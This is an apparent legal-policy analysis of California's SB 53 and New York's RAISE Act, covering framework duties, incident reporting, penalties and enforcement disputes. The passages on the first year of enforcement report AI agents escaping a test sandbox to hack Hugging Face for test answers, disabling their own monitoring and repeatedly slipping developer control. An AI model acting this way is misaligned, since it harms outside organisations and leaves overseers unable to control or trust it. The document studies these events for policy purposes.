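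The rule on theft is hard to defend. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt, and by then it might be impossible to connect the injury to the theft. An earlier warning would let officials prepare for an attack with the stolen model. SB 1047 would not have made the duty to report a theft depend on an injury, and the July version of SB 53 would have required developers to report any theft of weights.

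The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The initial report needs only a short description, and the developer can amend it later, so the trade groups' objection that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days seems minor.

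Members of the public can also report incidents, though the office only has to review developers' reports. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary that does not identify the companies.

The office may also accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses to follow the federal rule violates California law whenever it fails to comply with that rule.

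### The ten topics of a framework

A large frontier developer must publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters, in the words of the code section that Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* reproduces:

1. **Standards.** The developer explains how it incorporates national and international standards and the best practices on which the industry agrees. The act does not name any particular standard.

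2. **Capability thresholds.** The developer explains how it defines the point at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses whether a model has reached that point. These "may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

3. **Safeguards.** The framework covers how the developer applies mitigations in response to what it finds. These might include training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring how customers use it.

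4. **Decisions to release or use a model.** The developer describes how it reviews its assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

5. **Outside evaluators.** This topic concerns the use of third parties to assess both the risks and how well the safeguards work.

6. **Updates.** The developer explains when it will revise the framework. It also explains how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report, so the company largely determines when an upgraded model counts as new.

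7. **Security.** The framework describes how the developer protects unreleased weights against outsiders and its own staff.

8. **Incidents.** The developer sets out how it identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them.

9. **Internal governance.** The company describes the arrangements that make sure its staff carry out everything else in the framework.

10. **Internal use.** The developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people or systems overseeing it.

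SB 53 requires a developer to describe its "approaches" to outside testing, so the developer can decide whether outsiders test every model or only those it is concerned about. The Assembly committee wrote in September that the bill prescribed no particular standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It is less clear whether a developer could write that it uses no capability thresholds, because the statute refers to the thresholds that the developer uses.

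The phrase about tiered thresholds lets a developer create the graduated duties that the law lacks. One company might decide to tighten security once a model can help trained biologists make a pathogen, and to withhold a model that can help beginners do so unless its safeguards have withstood a determined attack. Another might use a single threshold for both precautions, and either approach appears lawful.

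Companies can redact the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no provision that lets the attorney general demand the unredacted version.

### Following the framework, and changing it

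SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. So a promise that a company once made voluntarily becomes a legal duty, and the attorney general can sue the company for breaking it.

Suppose two companies each release a model without outside testing. One had promised in its framework that an independent laboratory would check whether each new model gives help with pathogens, while the other had written only that it would consider outside testing where appropriate. The first company has broken the law and may have to pay up to $1 million, but the second probably has not, even though it took no more care and promised much less.

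A company's lawyers will notice this and may advise it to replace firm commitments with vague ones. But Anthropic, which supported the bill, told the legislature that without SB 53, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. The law does make it harder to drop a commitment quietly. How far companies will weaken the wording is an empirical question, and public criticism may matter as much as fines, since anyone can compare the published frameworks.

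A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It doesn't need anyone's permission to make the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

This weakens the duty to comply. Suppose a framework prohibits the release of any model above a certain threshold, and the company's new model exceeds it. The company could raise the threshold, release the model and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. The statute does not clearly settle whether the published version remains binding until the company replaces it. The company could not legally lie about its reasons, though, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

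Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties. They apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 1047's largest fines would have risen with the cost of training and could have been many times higher.

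The trade groups nonetheless called $1 million excessive for a possible paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation. A late document would probably not draw the maximum, since the penalty has to reflect the severity of the violation. A more serious concern is that the maximum may not deter a company that could earn far more by releasing a model early.

### What the legislature dropped in 2025

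Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). At that point it dealt with whistleblowers and a proposed public computing cluster called CalCompute. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after Bommasani and colleagues published their report for Newsom. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new duties as turning the leading developers' voluntary commitments into law.

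Wiener left the most disputed parts of SB 1047 out of SB 53, including the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The Assembly privacy committee then strengthened SB 53 in mid-July, and amendments on September 2 and 5 narrowed it.

| Subject | Version of mid-July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue line | $100 million, with no duties below it | $500 million, with lighter duties below it |
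| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| Maximum fine | $10 million for the worst repeat violations | $1 million |
| Model reaches the developer's own danger threshold | Developer reports it the first time | No report required |
| Reasons for releasing a model | Developer publishes them | No such requirement |
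| Assessments of risk from internal use | Developer publishes them | Developer sends confidential summaries to the state |

Changes to the bill after July reduced the duties of some frontier developers and increased those of others. The July version of the bill applied only to developers that passed both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold. A frontier developer with $300 million in revenue would have had all the duties under that version, and now has only the lighter ones. One with $50 million would have had none, but now has to publish basic reports and disclose incidents.

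The committee had argued strongly for audits in July, comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. It also heard that the field had few qualified auditors and no settled standards, so it delayed the requirement until 2030. An auditor would have checked whether the company followed its protocol and identified any passage too unclear to check. Identifying unclear passages would have directly addressed the incentive to write vaguely, and nothing in the enacted law replaces it.

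Losing the requirement to publish reasons probably matters as much. The July version would have made developers explain why their evidence supported their conclusions, why they decided to release the model and what limits their assessments had. These explanations make up much of a safety case. Under the enacted law, a large developer might report that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons and found the risk to be low, without explaining how the tests supported that conclusion.

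The July version also let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, starting in 2027, but he could not extend it to poorly funded developers, or to those well behind the frontier, without new legislation. In September the legislature replaced this power with a requirement that the California Department of Technology review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year. The first review is due by January 1, 2027, and only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations.

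The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The Assembly committee expected that the department might recommend criteria based on what models can do. Letting developers know before training whether the law applies favors criteria based on compute instead, because developers often learn a model's abilities only after training it.

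### Who answers the five questions

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address weapons, unsupervised attacks and crimes, and loss of control, at the scale in the definition. The developer can add other dangers, such as cyberattacks that people direct, but doesn't have to.

The developer decides what level of capability is dangerous and what evidence would show that a model is below it. No state agency approves the thresholds or specifies a test. The transparency report must summarize the assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a reader can at least see whether a company relied entirely on its own staff.

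SB 53 does not define an acceptable level of residual risk, either as a number or as a standard like SB 1047's "unreasonable risk". A company could publish an assessment showing a serious chance of catastrophe and release the model the same day, if its own framework allowed this. The act leaves existing legal duties in place, so if the model then caused a disaster, victims could sue for negligence and use the company's assessment as evidence.

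The developer also decides whether to release the model. Outsiders can check that decision against the published documents, and the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. It lists how detailed a framework needs to be among the choices California still has to make.

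California may soon take some of these decisions away from developers. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have authority to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom had recently signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks more closely (CBS News, *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*).

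## How SB 53 has worked in its first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the first public accusation that a company had broken it came about six weeks later. In July, experimental OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, but the law's reporting rule did not cover the incident. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November under two much older laws. He does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53, so nobody knows yet how a court would read its main provisions.

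### The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous abilities. A high rating means the model could help cause significant harm through cyberattacks, especially if someone automates it or uses it at scale.

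The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of apparently releasing the model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber risk (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards aim to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the release would be a violation if the accusation is correct.

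OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the company's full testing and governance process without showing long-range autonomy. It based that conclusion on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

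Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI would struggle to prove that the new one lacked the ability. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

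A court would first have to decide what the framework promised. If it promised safeguards for every model with a high cyber rating, OpenAI broke that promise regardless of how little autonomy the model had. SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework. If OpenAI honestly misread the framework, the fine might be smaller, but the violation would remain.

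If OpenAI's reading is right, a court would have to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, or perhaps only whether OpenAI had assessed this in the way it promised. OpenAI would find the second much easier to show, because SB 53 sets no standard for the evidence.

The safety report may also have changed the framework rather than explained it, and OpenAI would have had to publish and justify a material change. If a court accepted a note in a product's safety report as a clarification, a developer could decide what a promise meant on the day it would otherwise break it. The Midas Project's argument about timing therefore seems stronger than its argument about autonomy, which depends on how much the benchmarks measure.

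### The missing risk tiers

In May, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirement. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the framework's main commitment was to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The model would get a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier would require its own mitigations.

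The Midas Project reported in September that OpenAI had not published a single tier since then. The group looked at the GPT-5.6 preview from June, GPT-5.6 from July and GPT-6 Astra from September, whose system cards had no sections for the four categories. It accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times during the year.

OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It said it invests heavily in evaluating new risks and developing safeguards, and shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It also said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation of our approach" to the most serious risks, while the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. OpenAI had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest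 level, which means the model can carry out advanced cyberattacks on its own.

This is a fairly good answer on cybersecurity, where the public probably learns as much from a "critical" rating as it would from a tier, but it does not work for loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk, so OpenAI had nothing to offer in place of the missing tier.

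In court, much would depend on which document counts as the framework SB 53 requires. OpenAI's reply makes the Frontier Governance Framework sound like a guide to how the company's existing practices fit the law. But if OpenAI published it to satisfy SB 53, a judge would probably hold the company to it.

The judge would then have to find out whether OpenAI assigned the tiers at all. If it never did, it failed to follow its framework. If it assigned them privately, it may have followed the framework, but its release reports may still fall short because they must summarize catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

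Most manipulation falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so OpenAI didn't have to promise anything about harmful manipulation in its framework. It did, and that promise may be binding because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework as written.

The maximum fine depends on how a court counts violations. At $1 million per violation, it would be $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, and $12 million if each of the 12 missing tiers counted separately.

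The September accusation is easier to check than the February one, because anyone can open a system card and look for a tier. But companies may not keep making such firm commitments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a safety index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. Competition might explain this even if SB 53 played no part, but the law evidently did not prevent it.

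### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack, with their safeguards reduced to show everything they could do. The models were supposed to stay in a test environment with no route to the open internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it. They apparently did so because they had inferred that it might hold the answers to the test.

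California says about 700 agents (copies of the models working with little human direction) took part over roughly two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on July 21.

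SB 53 did not require that disclosure. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident fell short of the reporting threshold. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the intrusion clearly does not match three of them.

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury | The agents accessed datasets, and there are no reports of injuries | No |
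| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, with no reported injuries | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision, but nothing suggests more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | No |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, showing materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents got around OpenAI's controls during a hacking test | Arguable |

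The second and third rows fail only because the harm was too small. The incident involved an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer's control, both of which are on SB 53's list of catastrophic risks.

The fourth row is the only one under which OpenAI might have had to report, because it doesn't require an injury. The main reason it might not apply is that it requires deception. Public accounts mostly describe the models leaving the test environment by bypassing its security rather than by deceiving anyone.

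The exception for tests may not cover the OpenAI incident. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment. If the agents did deceive OpenAI while escaping that environment, the company would have trouble arguing that it had set out to test for this. It could still argue that the incident did not show a material increase in catastrophic risk, though an autonomous attack on another company looks like fairly good evidence that it did.

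In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This later discovery comes closer to the fourth category because the agents seem to have been in ordinary use and interfered with the monitoring itself. Incident reports are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI sent one to the state.

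SB 1047 would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, because its reporting rule applied to models that acted on their own and raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished. Pho reports that by September he was saying Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

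A wider definition would have solved only part of the problem. Developers have to report an incident only after they discover it, so companies with worse monitoring will report later. OpenAI says it learned of this incident from Hugging Face. The attorney general alleges that for weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Other states reacted before California did. In early August, 15 state attorneys general demanded transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In their letter, they told OpenAI to preserve its records and said the company might have broken state and federal law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney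 General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives two legal grounds on its first page. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. People usually associate public nuisance with harms such as pollution, but Bonta applies it to the danger that escaped agents pose to anyone with a computer on the internet.

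Bonta alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company misled the public by promising secure test environments and robust monitoring while failing to follow its internal policies. The complaint describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases that held health information and one that gave agents administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

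OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company says that since July it has published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and created a framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what the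 company intended. It also says it takes the problem seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office on safety standards for the whole industry.

OpenAI is right that it was not alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of the Hugging Face announcement. That may help OpenAI against the claim that its testing was unusually careless, but it helps much less against the claim of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own safeguards.

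### Why the older laws were useful

Neither of the two legal grounds depends on SB 53, but the act could still matter to the case. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful practices, so a plaintiff can prove a violation of it by proving a violation of another statute. The allegations that OpenAI ignored its own policies and misled the public resemble two kinds of conduct that SB 53 prohibits. To rely on SB 53, the state would have to show that the policies OpenAI allegedly ignored were part of the framework the act requires, or that OpenAI's statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with that framework.

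The older laws let Bonta argue directly that the testing itself was unfair or dangerous to the public. Under SB 53, he would need a broken promise, a false statement, a missing document or an unreported incident of a kind the act covers. If OpenAI had promised little about how it would isolate models during tests, it could have tested them carelessly without violating the act.

He can also ask for more than the fines in SB 53's penalty section. The lawsuit seeks a court order requiring OpenAI to stop the practices, remove the danger, return money it improperly obtained, and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

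The fines could be smaller than under SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. It might instead count misleading communications with the public, and 10,000 of those would cost each defendant $25 million. Even so, an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

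Neither older law has a compute or revenue threshold. A small company whose model was trained with 10^24 operations could face the same lawsuit if its agents broke into Hugging Face, although SB 53 would not apply to it. Newsom complained that SB 1047 would miss dangerous small models, but the older laws do not have that weakness for this kind of harm.

The drawback is that developers get little guidance in advance. No statute specifies how well they must isolate a model during a hacking test, so a court may have to decide afterward whether OpenAI did enough. SB 1047 would have raised much the same question, but would have given the court a list of factors and a safety protocol to judge the developer by.

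### OpenAI's proposed amendments

In August, three months before the lawsuit, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company said the act should "be amended to expand safeguards". Constantin notes that no other major AI lab had yet asked for changes to the law.

OpenAI wants the law to make developers monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents while they are still in training or evaluation. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. A serious incident, in the definition Constantin quotes, is behavior that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential data.

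That definition fits Hugging Face closely, and because it covers conduct that *could* have this effect, nobody would have to wait for an injury. It is narrow in other ways:

- Agents that took over OpenAI's own research systems would not count, since no third party was involved.
- Agents that turned off their own monitoring would not count either, for the same reason.
- An attack that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any records would probably not count, because the definition requires a compromise of confidential information as well as a breach of security.

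The proposal would therefore address a repeat of what happened in July, but not several of the things that made it possible. When a model escapes its developer's control inside the company, that is a warning about what it may do outside, yet the state would still not learn of it. A duty to monitor would also help the public only if developers had to report what they found, and the request, as Constantin describes it, does not include reporting.

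Extending the law to models in training would not have been enough on its own. The injury and damage requirements excluded the July incident from two of the four categories, and would have done so even if the models had been on public sale.

OpenAI goes further in a later policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It argues that its investigations show a need for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. It wants governments to require developers, the companies that host models, and the businesses and people who use them to secure the systems they control. It also wants stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release, which SB 53 does not provide for. OpenAI would thus accept more regulation than it did in 2025, though much of the new burden would also fall on other companies.

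### Who checks the companies' claims

In November 2025, before the law took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the act had no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected the state to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That was a good forecast. A nonprofit found the missing tiers by reading public documents, Hugging Face discovered the July attack, and the attorney general learned about the 80 losses of control through an investigation.

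The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation of the first Midas complaint, so it may be investigating the allegations even though there appear to have been no penalties. But companies deciding how seriously to take their frameworks have no example of a fine to consider.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, is more hopeful about the law. It argues that policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to help by producing evidence for later laws. By that measure, its first year was mixed. The published frameworks gave the Midas Project something to compare with OpenAI's conduct, but the most important evidence about escaping agents came from outside the law's reporting system.

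To address some of this, the study recommends that California strengthen the organizations that evaluate models, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how to sort that information when it arrives. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow extremely fast. After working on the study, several contributors moved to organizations with a direct interest in these choices. One now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, another at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI. Their moves show how few experts California would have to choose from when it needs independent evaluators.

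Automated research also provides the year's best example of what an outside evaluator can add. In August, Anthropic published a risk report that discussed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The speedup matters because a company's models may start to improve faster than its staff can test them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two.

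METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that calling the speedup roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

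The public report therefore understated the acceleration, or at least how close Anthropic thought it might be to two. SB 53's ban on false and misleading statements would probably not have corrected this. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that the omission was material when METR considered the risk low. METR could identify the problem because it had both versions and knew the subject well enough to see what the shorter one left out.

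Readers still have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under weaker terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing.

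Anthropic agreed to all of these terms voluntarily. Under SB 53 it could have refused METR access altogether, as long as it followed whatever its framework said about outside evaluators.

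## New York's RAISE Act in its successive versions, and the Illinois law

Less than a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its central prohibition, the same as SB 1047's, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. The rewritten act follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

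### The bill that passed in June 2025

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored New York's *Responsible AI safety and education act*. The Senate version introduced in March 2025 mentioned an audit report and had a section on protections for employees. The text that passed in June had neither, although a summary in the National Law Review lists protection from retaliation among the act's provisions.

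The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model by the same two conditions as SB 1047. The model had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the computing cost, valued as in SB 1047, had to exceed $100 million. Unlike SB 1047, the bill gave no official the power to adjust the compute threshold.

The bill also covered some much smaller models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or the answers it produces, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The smaller model's compute total can therefore understate its abilities. The bill treated a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million and the larger model met both of the main conditions. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed used earlier for SB 1047, $5 million buys about 3.6×10^24 operations,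 roughly one twenty-eighth of the main threshold.

The distillation clause partly addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 would miss dangerous small models, but it was narrower than it looks. The duties applied only to a "large developer", defined as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation for such models. Anyone whose model met the main conditions had already spent that much, so the spending requirement mattered mostly for companies that distilled other people's models. A startup that spent $6 million each time it distilled a leading lab's model would have had no duties until it had trained 17 such models. The clause also required the larger model to meet the main conditions itself, so a model distilled from another distilled model seems to have fallen outside it.

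"Critical harm" meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. If someone else inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if its conduct was a substantial factor and it could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the harm.

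Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write and implement a safety and security protocol that closely resembled SB 1047's. As under SB 1047, the developer had to keep records that would let outsiders repeat its tests. Those tests also had to consider whether people could run the model with more computing power and whether the model could evade control. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol, but the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask for the rest.

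The bill left out SB 1047's shutdown and audit requirements and the duties that applied before training. A developer could therefore have trained a model for months before the bill required it to guard against theft. But, as in SB 1047, the duties did apply to a company's own use of a model, except use for development, testing or legal compliance.

The bill also prohibited deployment that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction, and for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

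Suppose a developer's own biologists find that its model saves trained scientists weeks of work on a dangerous virus, and the developer decides that its filters make the risk acceptable. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have challenged that decision in court before anyone was hurt. The judge would have had the protocol and the test records, but less guidance than under SB 1047, because the bill listed no factors for deciding what was reasonable.

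As under SB 1047, developers had 72 hours to report incidents such as model theft or a model acting on its own, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been injured. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which California did not require OpenAI to report, would very likely have qualified.

### The conditional signature

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, in return for a promise that the legislature would pass a second bill amending it, known in New York as a chapter amendment. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the second bill on January 6, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts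 RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026.

Summaries from that winter therefore contradict each other. Some describe the compute-cost conditions in the text Hochul had signed, while others, including Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, give the $500 million revenue line she had negotiated. The June text was due to take effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law, so this stricter version seems to have been formally in force for eight days.

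### What changed in March 2026

The New York State Senate's amendment, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the June text.

| Subject | June 2025 text | Amended act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Above 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
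| Developers with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on computation for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Main document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework on the same ten topics as California's |
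| A company's own use of its model | Counts as deployment | Does not count, but the state receives summaries of any risk assessments |
| Deployment at unreasonable risk | Prohibited | No provision |
| Injunctions | Available to the attorney general | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The act no longer includes the bar on deployment. The only remaining prohibition applies to a large developer that has not filed a disclosure statement with the state or paid its share of the regulator's costs. A developer that has done both may release a model it considers dangerous if its own framework permits this and it publishes the required report without misleading anyone. The legislature's statement of intent still mentions developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the sections that follow contain no such duty.

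The amended act also leaves other laws in place. If a New York developer's testing endangered the public, the attorney general could still look for an older statute to sue under, as Bonta did in California.

The new trigger changes which companies have the full set of duties. A company with $2 billion in revenue that spent $95 million training a model with 1.1×10^26 operations would have had no duties under the June text, but will have all of them in January. A startup with $100 million in revenue that spent $150 million on a similar model would have had all of them under the June text. It now has only the lighter duties, such as basic release reports and incident reports, and the act sets no penalty for ignoring them. Distilled models are no longer covered unless their own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

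New York also adopted California's narrower list of critical safety incidents, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably go unreported there too.

### What New York adds to California's rules

New York and California require a developer's framework to cover the same topics, but their instructions differ slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the two states require identical frameworks. However, a sentence promising outside tests "where appropriate" might satisfy California and fall short in New York, where the attorney general can seek a penalty for a noncompliant document. No court has interpreted the wording yet.

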